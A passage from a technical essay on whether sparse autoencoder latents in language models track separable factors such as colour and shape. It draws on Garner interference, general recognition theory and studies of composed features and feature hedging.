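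Burns tried to separate these influences by adding a third dimension. Eighteen people each spent eight one-hour sessions sorting either colours or computer-generated faces that varied in weight, age and gender. If irrelevant variation disrupts attention, adding more of it should slow people further. For colours, average sorting times were 686 milliseconds at baseline, 741 when one irrelevant dimension varied (ordinary filtering) and 701 when both did. For faces, they were 781, 817 and 787. Adding the second irrelevant dimension often made people faster, which none of the existing models could explain.

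A later experiment, reported in *Garner Interference Is Not Solely Driven By Stimulus Uncertainty* (Burns, 2016), had a different result. It kept the number of colours at four and varied either one or two irrelevant dimensions. Varying the second dimension increased the interference, and extra stimuli cannot explain the increase because there were none. This result deserves more weight than the earlier one because the experiment tested ten people for each relevant dimension rather than three, and each person took part in a single session, which left less time to develop special strategies.

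Other researchers also disagree about the cause. In *Decomposing the Garner interference paradigm*, Dyson and Quinlan (2010) tested people with sounds that varied in pitch, loudness and location. They concluded that uncertainty about the next stimulus always slowed people, while irrelevant variation did so only sometimes. Niv added a new baseline condition to the tasks and concluded the opposite, finding no sign that uncertainty mattered. A reaction-time difference by itself therefore doesn't show that people perceive two factors as one. The distinction is better supported where Garner's other measurements agree, as they do for brightness and saturation.

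### Learning to separate dimensions

If people learn which dimensions to separate, the right standard for a latent depends partly on a person's history. In free classification, young children tend to group objects by overall similarity, even when the dimensions are separable for adults, such as size and colour. Sanborn and colleagues also cite a study in which three-year-olds struggled with Type I, the one-dimensional problem, but did as well as adults on Type IV, where overall similarity helps, so they had evidently understood the task. Eight-year-olds had mastered Type I but were still worse than adults at Type II, which requires attention to two dimensions at once. Colour experts separate the dimensions of colour better than other adults do.

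REFRESH is a model of how such learning could happen. It groups objects by overall similarity and has no built-in list of separable dimensions. As it learns categories, it also learns what shape their clusters usually have. Pencils, for example, vary widely in colour but much less in shape, so in a space with axes for colour and shape they form a long cluster parallel to the colour axis. After many categories like this, the model becomes biased towards clusters parallel to an axis, and it learns a new category with such a cluster faster than one whose cluster runs diagonally.

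This explanation requires real categories to line up with the dimensions people treat as separate. Sanborn and colleagues analysed the features of natural categories and found that the categories tend to line up with shape and colour. After training on categories with these statistics, the model reproduced the main effects of separable dimensions in human learning, including how they differ between sets of stimuli. This fits what Soto and colleagues concluded, that dimensions are integral when useful categories can point in any direction. The model's results show that experience could be enough to produce separable dimensions, although people might also be born with some of them.

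Training experiments test the idea more directly. Robert Goldstone and Mark Steyvers blended four faces along two axes, one running from the first face to the second and the other from the third to the fourth. Neither axis matched a property with a name. Blunden and colleagues report that these axes produced Garner interference at first. People learned to sort the blends by a boundary at right angles to one axis, and the experimenters then rotated the boundary by 45 or 90 degrees.

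People were more accurate after the 90-degree rotation than after the 45-degree one. They seem to have learned to perceive the two axes, even though the experimenters had chosen them arbitrarily. If people had learned only which faces belonged together, the 45-degree rotation should have been easier. With faces spread evenly around the centre, the old answers would still be right for three quarters of them after a 45-degree rotation, but for only half after a 90-degree one.

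Attempts to repeat the effect have had mixed results. One group found no such learning with rounded shapes whose outlines varied in two ways. Another group found it with similar shapes, but only when training started with easy examples and gradually moved towards the boundary. Blending the original pictures by a different method also removed the effect. Goldstone and Steyvers did not repeat the Garner tasks after training, so their result is better evidence that people acquired privileged axes than that the axes became separable.

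Blunden and colleagues tested how individuals process these arbitrary axes in two experiments, in which sixteen people sorted blended faces, upright or inverted, into categories that depended on both axes. They compared the full distributions of response times with two kinds of model. In a coactive model, evidence about both axes goes into a single decision, as earlier work had found for brightness and saturation. In a parallel model, people reach a separate decision about each axis and respond as soon as one of them settles the answer. The coactive model fitted some participants and the parallel model fitted others. The same pair of dimensions can therefore be integral for one person and closer to separable for another, and a group average could hide both patterns.

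### Conflicting results for faces

Faces are a useful intermediate case because judging them involves knowledge as well as perception. Ganel and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Perceptual Integrality of Sex and Identity of Faces* (2002), asked people to judge either a face's sex or whether it was familiar. In three of the four experiments, variation in either property interfered with judgements of the other. In the other experiment, people could judge sex by hairstyle, and the two properties appeared separable.

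Ganel and Goshen-Gottstein call this false separability, because people were ignoring the parts of the face that carry both kinds of information. A convenient cue can remove interference even when people haven't separated the two properties. This is the reverse of the error that Cheng and Pachella described, in which a badly chosen axis creates interference. The same doubt could apply to a latent labelled "female face", since it might follow hairstyle in the examples a researcher happens to inspect.

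Studies of emotion and gender in faces have given less consistent results. *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces* (Fitousi, 2021) recounts that Patricia Le Gal and Vicki Bruce found that people could judge either property while ignoring the other. Anthony Atkinson and colleagues later found that gender interfered with judgements of emotion, but not the reverse. In both studies, however, people responded faster to some combinations than to others. Le Gal and Bruce's participants were faster with angry men and surprised women than with angry women and surprised men.

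An interaction of this kind has at least two possible sources. Lowered brows are a sign of anger and also typical of male faces, so the same expression may actually look angrier on a man. Or two faces may look equally angry, but people may need less evidence to call the man angry because they expect men to be angry. General recognition theory treats the first as a perceptual effect and the second as a shift in the decision rule. Fitousi combined this theory with Garner's tasks and found both effects. Stereotypes can therefore link two properties in people's judgements even when people perceive them separately.

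### From percepts to meanings

Many of the labels that researchers give latents refer to meanings, such as a topic or an attitude. *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, extends the distinction between integral and separable dimensions to meanings. It defines a domain as a set of dimensions that are integral with one another and separable from all others. For example, hue, saturation and brightness make up the domain of colour. A concept such as *apple* combines regions from several domains, including colour, shape and taste.

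Similarity judgements offer some support for treating domains as units. Johannesson, in *The Problem of Combining Integral and Separable Dimensions* (2001), used parallelograms that varied in height, tilt, saturation and brightness. The best description generally used a separate distance for each domain and then added the two:

d = (|Δheight| + |Δtilt|) + √(Δsaturation² + Δbrightness²)

For example, differences of 2 in height, 1 in tilt, 3 in saturation and 4 in brightness give 3 for shape and 5 for colour, or 8 in total. This rule did better than any single Minkowski exponent applied to all four dimensions, except when the stimuli were so alike that people confused them. But height and tilt are separable, so "shape" in this experiment is not a domain in Gärdenfors's strict sense. Johannesson also notes that psychologists know of few truly integral pairs of dimensions and that many other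 pairs fall between integral and separable, which makes the borders between domains a matter of degree.

Domains would give a more lenient standard for latents than particular axes would. A latent that mixed colour with shape would still fail, because people treat those domains as separate. But a latent could divide colours along an unusual axis and pass, since it would stay within one domain, where people's preference for particular axes is weaker.

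A few Garner experiments involve meaning. Ganel and Goshen-Gottstein cite studies in which people could judge either the physical size of a numeral or the number it stood for while ignoring the other, so a perceptual and a conceptual property of one object can be separable. They list the ink colour and the meaning of colour words as integral, though given the Stroop results, that classification depends on how easily people can tell one ink colour from another and one word from another. The familiarity of a face likewise depends on memory as well as on what is in view.

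None of these experiments paired two abstract or moral properties, so they give no direct evidence on whether people can separate properties such as honesty and kindness. To test this, researchers could adapt the filtering task by writing short descriptions of people who are honest or dishonest and kind or unkind, in all four combinations. Participants would sort the descriptions by honesty while kindness either stayed the same or varied.

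Cheng and Pachella's objection would be harder to answer here than it was for sounds, because Grau and Kemler Nelson could rescale their tones, but honesty has no comparable physical scale. If readers judged the honest but unkind person less honest than the honest and kind one, this interference might come from the wording, from a belief that good qualities go together, or from a real inability to consider honesty alone.

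Garner's filtering test cannot be used on some pairs of concepts. It requires crossed factors, whose values can combine freely. Killing and murder are nested factors, since every murder is a killing, so one of the four combinations, a murder that is not a killing, cannot exist. A person may understand how the two concepts differ, but the test cannot measure whether they are separable.

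## What separability would mean for a model's features

Garner measured separability by how quickly people sort things. The latents in a sparse dictionary don't sort things, so applying the idea to them requires a definition based on what a system represents. Ashby and Townsend (1986) gave such a definition in *Varieties of perceptual independence* as part of general recognition theory, which Fitousi later applied to emotion and gender in faces.

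### Three kinds of independence

The theory assumes that perception is noisy, so the same stimulus produces a slightly different impression each time. It also assumes that people divide the space of possible impressions into regions, one for each answer, and give the answer for the region where the impression falls.

Ashby and Soto, in *Multidimensional Signal Detection Theory*, illustrate this with four faces: a male teenager, a male adult, a female teenager and a female adult. Each time someone sees one of these faces, it looks a certain age and male to a certain degree, so the impression can be plotted as a point on a plane. Many viewings of the same face produce a cloud of points.

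*Perceptual independence* is a property of a single face. It holds for the male teenager if, on the occasions when he looks older than usual, he looks neither more nor less male. If *x* is perceived age and *y* is perceived maleness, their joint probability is then the product of the separate ones:

p(x, y | male teenager) = p(x | male teenager) × p(y | male teenager)

*Perceptual separability* compares faces. Age is perceptually separable from gender if changing the gender leaves the whole distribution of perceived ages the same:

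p(x | male teenager) = p(x | female teenager)

p(x | male adult) = p(x | female adult)

This can hold in one direction only. Perceived age may stay the same when gender changes, while perceived maleness depends on age.

*Decisional separability* concerns the answer a person gives. Someone might judge a face to be an adult's whenever it looks older than 20. Their decision about age is separable from gender if the cutoff stays at 20 however male or female the face looks.

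Some invented numbers show how one of the three can hold when another fails. If the male adult looks 30 on average and the female adult looks 26, age is not separable from gender, even if perceived age and maleness vary independently across viewings of each face. If both adults have the same distribution of perceived ages, separability holds for them, even if the male adult looks more male whenever he looks older. And if someone perceives both adults' ages alike but sets the borderline between teenager and adult higher for female faces, at 24, they will mistake the female adult for a teenager more often than they mistake the male adult for one.

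Researchers cannot always tell from people's mistakes whether perception or decision is responsible. Ashby and Soto explain that with only four stimuli and straight boundaries between responses, any model without decisional separability has an equivalent model with it that predicts exactly the same answers. Experiments with three values on each dimension can usually distinguish the two models.

In a sparse autoencoder, researchers can read both stages directly. Each latent's value before the nonlinearity corresponds to the impression, and its threshold corresponds to the borderline. ReLU and JumpReLU thresholds are the same for every input, so decisional separability holds automatically. It can fail in a TopK dictionary. For example, if *k* is 2, a "red" latent may have a value of 4 on both a red square and a red circle. If only one other latent has a higher value on the square but two do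 on the circle, the "red" latent stays active on the square and drops to zero on the circle, so shape affects whether it is active.

### From percepts to activations

*Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations* (Soto, Vucovich and Ashby, 2018) extends separability from perception to neurons. It treats a population of neurons as a set of channels, each with an average response to every stimulus and some random noise. Colour has *encoding separability* from shape if the distribution of all the channels' responses to a given colour is the same for every shape. Colour has *decoding separability* if an estimate of colour, computed from those responses, has the same distribution for every shape. On this account, perceptual separability is a kind of decoding separability in which later stages of the brain compute the estimate.

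A language model's activations can take the place of the channels. Each latent's encoder weights then act as a linear decoder, and the latent's activation is the decoder's estimate after thresholding. So the claim that a latent tracks colour alone is a claim about decoding separability.

Encoding separability guarantees decoding separability, but the reverse is not true. Suppose two channels respond (4, 1) to a red circle and (4, 3) to a red square. The responses differ, so encoding separability fails. Decoding separability holds for a decoder that reads only the first channel, because it returns 4 for both shapes, but fails for one that adds the channels, because it returns 5 and 7. A latent is also just one way of reading the model's activations. If its activation changes with shape, the model's activations must change too, but they may also change with shape when the latent's activation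 does not.

Encoding separability would be too strict a standard for a whole layer. If the layer carries any information about shape, red circles and red squares must produce different activations, even if the model separates colour from shape cleanly.

Soto and colleagues applied the theory to brain scans of people looking at two men's faces, each with a neutral and a sad expression. In an earlier experiment with the same faces, people had perceived expression separately from identity but not identity separately from expression. In their main analysis of the scans, the researchers found no significant failure of separability for either property. In an exploratory analysis, they found one region where separability failed more strongly for identity. This fits the earlier result but needs confirmation.

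### Four ideas that are easy to confuse with separability

Statistical independence concerns how often values occur together. In a fruit shop, colour and shape are correlated because most long fruit is yellow, but people can still judge shape while ignoring colour. In Garner's filtering task, brightness and saturation are uncorrelated by design, yet each interferes with judgements of the other. Garner and Morton (1969), in *Perceptual Independence*, distinguished independence as zero correlation from independence as "performance parity", which roughly means that people do as well with two dimensions as with each alone. Likewise, two latents may each mix colour with shape even if their activations are uncorrelated, or each track a single factor even if their activations are correlated.

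Linear separability is a property of categories rather than dimensions. Two categories are linearly separable if a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, can divide them. Light and dark colour chips are linearly separable even though brightness and saturation are integral dimensions. In Shepard's Type II problem, one category contains black squares and white triangles, and the other contains white squares and black triangles. No straight line in a plane of colour and shape can divide these categories, although people readily separate colour from shape.

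The confusion matters because researchers often test a model with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on its activations. Suppose a probe for "red" returns 9 for red circles, 6 for red squares, 2 for blue circles and 1 for blue squares. With a cut-off of 4, the probe is always right, even though its output is a third lower for red squares than for red circles. Soto and colleagues criticise a similar inference in brain imaging, where researchers train a classifier to recognise people with one expression and test it on another. A classifier that recognises people across expressions does not establish separability, though failure to do so is evidence against it.

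An encoder can read two features separately even if their directions are not orthogonal (perpendicular). If a model represents colour along (1, 0) and shape along (0.6, 0.8), the directions are about 53 degrees apart. An encoder direction of (1, −0.75) reads colour and ignores shape, because its dot product with the colour direction is 1 and with the shape direction is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

Orthogonal directions don't guarantee separate readings either. Suppose the activations are (4, 1) for red circles, (2, −1) for red squares, (−4, 1) for blue circles and (−2, −1) for blue squares. The average difference between red and blue is (6, 0), and the average difference between circles and squares is (0, 2), so the two directions are orthogonal. But the reading along the colour direction still varies with shape, from 4 for a red circle to 2 for a red square. In the brain scans, differences in orthogonality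 explained only 1.35% of the variation in separability for identity and 0.44% for expression.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) call two concepts causally separable if their values can vary freely. Language and gender are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of language and gender. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot undergo both changes at once.

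This is nearly the same as saying that the factors are crossed. A filtering test requires crossed factors, but crossing them does not determine the result. Brightness and saturation, for example, vary freely but are still integral. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026), a study of how accurately people read simple visual displays, found that varying either saturation or luminance strongly disturbed judgements of the other, though the effect was much greater in one direction. Some later work uses a stricter definition. In *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), two concepts are causally separable if intervening on one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. Factors can fail this condition even when all their combinations exist.

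Park and colleagues connect causal separability to orthogonality, but only after changing how they measure angles. A language model scores each possible next word by the dot product of a context vector and the word's vector. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix and every context vector by the inverse of that matrix's transpose leaves the dot products and the model's predictions unchanged, but it can change the angles between word vectors. For example, a matrix that leaves (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1) turns a right angle into one of 45 degrees. Since training depends only on the predictions, ordinary angles need not mean anything.

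Park and colleagues therefore propose a "causal inner product", which measures angles so that causally separable concepts are perpendicular. To estimate it, they assume that when a word is drawn at random from the vocabulary, with every word equally likely, its value on one concept does little to predict its value on a causally separable one. They acknowledge that the same concepts may be correlated in ordinary text.

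Their experiments with the language model LLaMA-2 found the expected pattern, but later work made it weaker evidence. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in a space with many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of research, reports that the orthogonality occurs "practically everywhere, even at places they should not".

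### A filtering test for latents

A direct test of separability needs inputs that cross two factors. For colour and shape, a researcher could use many short passages about red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares, with the same range of wording for each combination. The researcher records a latent's activation on every passage, then measures how much it changes when one factor changes and the other stays fixed. The following figures are invented.

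| Latent | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Average change with colour | Average change with shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For latent B, changing red to blue lowers the activation by 6 for circles and 4 for squares, an average of 5. Changing circle to square lowers it by 2 for red and leaves it at 0 for blue, an average of 1. The averages ignore the direction of each change. If they didn't, the changes for a latent active only on red circles and blue squares would cancel, and it would score zero for both factors.

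Latent A tracks colour and ignores shape. Latent B mostly tracks colour, but shape also affects it. Latents C and D each respond equally to colour and shape. C is a combination latent, which activates only when the input is both red and a circle. D's activation rises by a fixed amount for red and a fixed amount for a circle, so the effect of shape is the same whatever the colour. The averages don't distinguish C from D, so the researcher also needs the activation for each of the four combinations of colour and shape.

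For latents A, B and C, the zeros on blue inputs may hide an effect of shape. If B's values before thresholding were −1 for blue circles and −3 for blue squares, shape would affect B on blue inputs too, but the nonlinearity would set both values to zero. Researchers should therefore also compare the values before thresholding, and report the changes on red inputs separately.

Separability can also fail when the averages match. A latent might have an activation of 6 on every passage about a red circle, but 0 on half the passages about red squares and 12 on the rest. Both averages are 6, but the distributions differ. Soto and colleagues base their measure on the area between two estimated distributions, which is zero if they match exactly. With limited data, the area will always be above zero, so a useful baseline is the area between the distributions for two random halves of the passages about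 red circles. In a large dictionary, some latents will also appear separable by chance, so the researcher should choose latents on one set of passages and test them on another.

How much change to tolerate is a matter of judgement, since human separability also comes in degrees. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* found that varying colour shifted errors in judging length by at most 0.085 log units, and describes this as low interference rather than proof of independence. Human data should also determine which factors to cross, because people do not treat integral dimensions as separate, so a latent that mixes two of them does not clearly differ from human perception.

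Testing individual latents is necessary because a probe that uses all of them can succeed even when each latent mixes several factors. Suppose two latents have values *c* for colour and *s* for shape. A rotation replaces them with (c + s)/√2 and (c − s)/√2, each of which mixes the factors. Adding the new values and dividing by √2 gives back *c*, so a probe with access to both recovers colour exactly. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that in a linear autoencoder with perpendicular decoder directions of length one, any such rotation leaves both the reconstruction and the best linear probe's predictions unchanged. A sparsity penalty normally removes this freedom to rotate, but the resulting axes need not be the ones people use. *DSReg* (2026), which studies models of physical environments, notes that after a rotation, changing one latent changes several physical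 factors at once, although checks on the full set of latents give the same results as before.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) did a related analysis of a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity. It mapped the average activation of SAE latents over moving stripes in eight orientations and at temporal frequencies from 1 to 8 hertz. It counted a latent as more selective if fewer of these conditions activated it. By that measure, a latent active for one orientation at one frequency is more selective than a latent that tracks an orientation at every frequency. The filtering test would rank the second latent higher.

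The inputs are easier to construct for some factors than for others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar that varies voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, so they knew the value of every factor in every sentence. For images, *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 usually also differ in properties such as stroke width, so researchers can only match them approximately. Some factors are hard to isolate in text too. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness does not correspond to particular pairs of words. Changing a true sentence into a false one also changes its subject matter, so an apparent effect of truthfulness may have another cause.

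### What the test leaves out

Garner interference is a difference in response time between two blocks of trials. A latent has no response time, and if the model processes each passage separately, the latent's activation on one passage doesn't depend on which others the researcher tests. Comparing activations between blocks, as Garner compared response times, would therefore show zero interference for every latent, including combination latents.

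The test for latents is closer to marginal response invariance, an analysis of the filtering block alone that Soto, Zheng and colleagues (2017) recommend in *Testing Separability and Independence of Perceptual Dimensions with General Recognition Theory*. It checks whether people identify the relevant value equally often at each level of the irrelevant one. Because it doesn't compare blocks, a change of context between them doesn't affect it, such as people's attention wandering more when more things vary.

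Garner's participants were told to sort by one dimension. A latent has no task, so the test can show that its activation is insensitive to shape, but not that anything selectively attended to colour. Researchers could add the instruction "sort by colour" to the prompt and see whether shape then affects the latent less. That would measure how the model responds to instructions, which is closer to selective attention but goes beyond the claim that the dictionary lists separate factors.

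### Distinguishing the model from the dictionary

The filtering test can show that a latent mixes two factors, but not why. The model may represent colour and shape separately, with the dictionary merging them. Or the model may have a direction for each combination of colour and shape, which a latent such as C accurately reflects. Passing the test doesn't establish that the model separates the factors, because the dictionary may have imposed separate axes on a representation that has none.

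To find out whether the model itself separates the factors, researchers can average its activations for each combination, without using the dictionary. If the model adds a direction for colour to a direction for shape, changing blue to red has the same effect on circles as on squares:

h(red circle) − h(blue circle) ≈ h(red square) − h(blue square)

If the model instead has four perpendicular directions, one for each combination, the two differences are perpendicular to each other.

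Finding a direction whose reading depends on colour but not shape doesn't show that the model represents the two separately. In the model with four perpendicular directions, the sum of the "red circle" and "red square" directions gives the same positive reading for both red inputs and zero for both blue ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction like this almost always exists for four conditions. A better test is to fit the colour direction on circles and squares and apply it to triangles. The reading still distinguishes red triangles from blue ones if the model has a shared colour direction, but is zero for both if every combination has its own perpendicular direction.

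If the colour direction works on new shapes but the latents mix colour with shape, the dictionary has probably merged factors that the model separates. If the direction also fails on new shapes, the latents may well be faithful to the model, but the model could also separate the factors nonlinearly, so that no single direction captures colour.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, made a similar comparison between models and their neurons. They divided a layer's activations into a part for content, a part for style and a remainder by sorting the existing neurons into groups, by rotating the axes first, or by applying a more flexible linear transformation that allows axes that aren't perpendicular. They trained each division on pairs of images that shared only one property, such as two images of the same scene in different artistic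 styles.

For the vision model Swin-Base, they then compared each image's nearest neighbours in the style part with those in the content part. When they sorted neurons into the two parts, the style neighbours were only 1.1 times as likely as the content neighbours to share the image's style. The ratio rose to 7.2 with rotation and 16.1 with the flexible transformation. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. The model therefore separates content from style to a considerable degree, although its individual neurons do not. Each part spans many dimensions, so this is evidence for separate domains in Gärdenfors's sense, not for a single axis per factor. Repeating the comparison with latents instead of neurons would show whether a dictionary recovers the separation.

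Imposed axes are harder to detect. Suppose a model represents brightness and saturation as positions on a plane, and its activations spread evenly in every direction. Every pair of perpendicular axes then describes the plane equally well, and an SAE's loss doesn't depend on which way its latents point. If the random starting values produce latents for brightness and saturation, those latents will pass the filtering test, even though nothing in the model favours these axes over diagonal ones.

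If a model has no preferred axes, retraining the dictionary from different starting points should produce different axes each time. If the same axes recur, they may come from the model, the training inputs or the sparsity penalty, so researchers should also vary the inputs and the penalty. If the representation is curved, there may be no straight axes to find.

Researchers can also add a latent's decoder direction to the activations and see what changes later in the model. Mueller and colleagues found that this often altered several concepts, even though most latents' activations were sensitive to only one. A latent that measures one factor well can therefore be a poor way to control that factor alone.

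Researchers may also have crossed the wrong factors, as in Cheng and Pachella's triangle example. Before concluding that a latent mixes two factors, they should check whether a single factor they did not include explains its activations better.

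## Why a sparsity penalty can prefer combinations to independent factors

Even if a model represents colour and shape along separate directions, neither part of an SAE's loss guarantees that the SAE will learn one latent for each colour and one for each shape. Many different sets of axes give the same reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty is lowest for the axes that need the fewest or smallest activations, and these may represent combinations such as "red circle".

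### What reconstruction leaves open

A decoder *D* and latent activations *z* give the reconstruction *Dz*. For any invertible matrix *R*,

Dz = (DR⁻¹)(Rz)

so a dictionary with decoder DR⁻¹ and activations Rz reconstructs every input equally well. The rotation that mixed colour and shape in the previous section is one such *R*. Without a sparsity penalty or a nonlinearity, nothing in training favours one dictionary over the other.

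The problem predates SAEs. In the 2010s, many researchers hoped that neural networks could learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images, with each unit following one factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions about the method and the data. If the factors are independent, they can be recombined in infinitely many ways into new variables that have the same joint distribution but each depend on all the old ones. The simplest case is two independent, normally distributed factors with equal variance, whose joint distribution looks the same after any rotation. The images alone are therefore not enough to identify which variables produced them.

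Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The settings and random starting points seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers could not pick out the good models without labels for the factors. They added that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. For example, linear independent component analysis can recover independent factors if the data are weighted sums of them and the factors' distributions are not bell-shaped. SAEs also assume that the data are weighted sums, in their case of features whose values are mostly zero.

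The second assumption matters because L1 depends on the axes. An input at (3, 0) has an L1 of 3 on the original axes. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, its activations are 2.12 and 2.12, for an L1 of 4.24, so the penalty favours the original axes. An input at (3, 3) has an L1 of 6 on the original axes, but its activations on the rotated axes are 4.24 and 0, so the penalty favours the rotated axes. The penalty therefore favours the axes that inputs tend to lie along. These are the factors' own axes if factors usually occur one at a time, or the diagonals if they usually occur together.

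### Two colours and two shapes

The argument that combination latents are an artefact of the penalty has four premises:

- Every input has one value of each factor, such as one colour and one shape.
- The model gives each value its own direction and adds the directions together.
- The dictionary is wide enough to have a latent for every combination.
- The values in a combination always have the same relative strength, so a single direction can represent it exactly.

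If all four are true, one latent can replace two without worsening reconstruction, and a penalty on activations favours the replacement. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, credit Demian Till with the worry that SAEs may learn common combinations instead of a model's "true features". Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the argument to colours and shapes. They think the problem can arise even when the model uses the two factors independently, and that it gets worse as dictionaries get wider.

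Suppose red, blue, circle and square are four perpendicular directions of length one. With coordinates in that order, a red circle is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue square is (0, 1, 0, 1). One dictionary has a latent for each colour and each shape. The other has a latent for each combination, and its "red circle" latent has the decoder direction (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0).

| | Separate latents | Combination latents |
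|---|---|---|
| Width | 4 | 4 |
| Activations on a red circle | Red 1, circle 1 | Red circle 1.41 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute the combination latents. For the "red circle" latent, it adds the red and circle values, subtracts 1 and multiplies by 1.41. This gives 1.41 for a red circle, 0 for a red square or a blue circle, and −1.41 for a blue square, which ReLU sets to zero. The example has no decoder bias. If we add one equal to the average of the four inputs, the lowest L1 is 1.41 for separate latents and 1 for combination latents, so the combinations still have the lower penalty.

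The L1 values of 2 and 1.41 in the table are the city-block and Euclidean lengths of the same activation vector. The Euclidean length is always smaller when both factors are present.

An L0 penalty is also lower for the combinations, because they use one active latent instead of two. For TopK, the result depends on *k*. With *k* = 1, separate latents can represent only the colour or the shape, which leaves a squared error of 1, while combination latents leave no error. With *k* = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so their losses are equal.

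### Limited width and varying intensities

Separate and combination latents need the same width in the special case of two factors with two values each. With *n* values per factor, separate latents need a width of 2*n* and combinations need *n*². Ten colours and ten shapes therefore need 20 separate latents or 100 combination latents, and a third factor with ten values raises these numbers to 30 and 1,000. Limited width favours separate latents, because a dictionary of 20 could represent every colour and shape separately but only 20 of the 100 combinations.

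However, a dictionary could combine schemes by having all 20 separate latents and using any spare width for the most common combinations. Suppose it has one latent left, which could represent either a common pair or a rare factor that has no latent yet. In the example above, a latent for the pair lowers L1 by 0.59 whenever the pair occurs. A latent for the rare factor removes a squared error of 1 whenever that factor occurs, but adds 1 to L1. If the penalty has a weight λ of 0.1, and we ignore shrinkage, each occurrence lowers the loss by 0.059 for the pair and 0.9 for the rare factor. The latent for the pair is then better if the pair is more than about 15 times as common as the rare factor. Some words are thousands of times as common as others, so this could easily happen with text.

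The premise about relative strength can also easily fail. Suppose the intensity of red, *a*, and the intensity of circle, *b*, vary independently. A "red circle" latent always adds equal amounts of each, so its best reconstruction is (a + b)/2 of both, with a squared error of (a − b)²/2. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the error is 0.125 and L1 is 1.06, while separate latents have no error and an L1 of 1.5. If both intensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, combination latents have an average error of 0.083 and an average L1 that is 0.29 lower than that of separate latents. Again ignoring shrinkage, combination latents then have the lower average loss only if λ is above about 0.28.

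### Experiments with composed features

Anders and colleagues tested the two-by-two case on a tiny network that had to reproduce four input features using two hidden units. The features came in two sets of two, and every input contained one feature from each set. All four pairs were equally common. The network stored the features of each set in opposite directions, as if red were (1, 0), blue (−1, 0), circle (0, 1) and square (0, −1). The researchers then trained SAEs on the hidden units' activations, using an L1 penalty.

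When the two features in a pair always had the same intensity, the SAEs mostly learned the pairs. Only one of five training runs found even one of the original features. Varying the learning rate and the penalty weight over two orders of magnitude didn't prevent this. When the intensities varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly, which surprised the researchers.

Independent intensities probably did not help because opposite features can cancel. A red circle with intensities 1 and 0.5 lies at (1, 0.5), which is the sum of (0.75, 0.75) from the "red circle" latent and (0.25, −0.25) from the "red square" latent. The L1 is 1.41 for these two latents, compared with 1.5 for separate latents. Averaged over intensities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 0.94 for combination latents and 1 for separate ones. Combination latents therefore have a slightly lower loss in this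 two-dimensional network. With four perpendicular directions, combination latents cannot cancel each other's errors in this way.

Anders and colleagues also ran a version in which 75% of inputs contained a single feature, because if features only ever occur in pairs, the pairs may be the more natural description of the data. More SAEs found the original features, but not reliably, and no learning rate or penalty weight was consistently better. By the same calculation as before, separate latents should now have the lower L1, at 0.63 against 0.77, so some of these failures may come from training getting stuck rather than from the loss itself.

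They also tried Till's proposed remedy, an extra penalty on overlap between decoder directions, and it didn't help. In this network the diagonals are perpendicular to each other, and so are the original axes, so the penalty favors neither. It might work better in the example with four perpendicular directions, where the cosine similarity is 0.5 between "red circle" and "red square" but 0 between "red" and "circle". Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the original features when each set is large, because any given pair is then rare, but they did not test this.

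### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrow dictionary has too few latents to represent every combination separately, but correlated factors cause a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied dictionaries that have a latent for one factor and none for another. If the two factors are correlated, training mixes part of the second into the latent for the first. The reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty, causes this mixing, which is called feature hedging.

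In one example, an SAE has a single latent to represent two perpendicular factors. The first factor occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with the second in another 10%. If the latent points along the first factor, the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards the second factor lowers the error to 0.07, because the reconstruction gets slightly worse for the 30% of inputs but much better for the 10%.

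Chanin and colleagues then trained single-latent SAEs on factors that were related in different ways:

- When the factors were independent, the latent followed the first factor alone.
- When the second factor was twice as likely to occur with the first as without it, the latent picked up some of the second factor under a weak L1 penalty, but not under a strong one.
- When the second factor was half as likely to occur with the first, the latent picked up a negative amount of it, and a stronger penalty made no difference.

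SAEs with a latent for each factor recovered both factors in the two correlated cases, so correlation causes this mixing only when the SAE has too few latents. If most red things in the training data are round, the "red" latent of a narrow SAE may respond more strongly to red circles than to red squares. It would then partly fail a filtering test, even though people would still call it a "red" latent.

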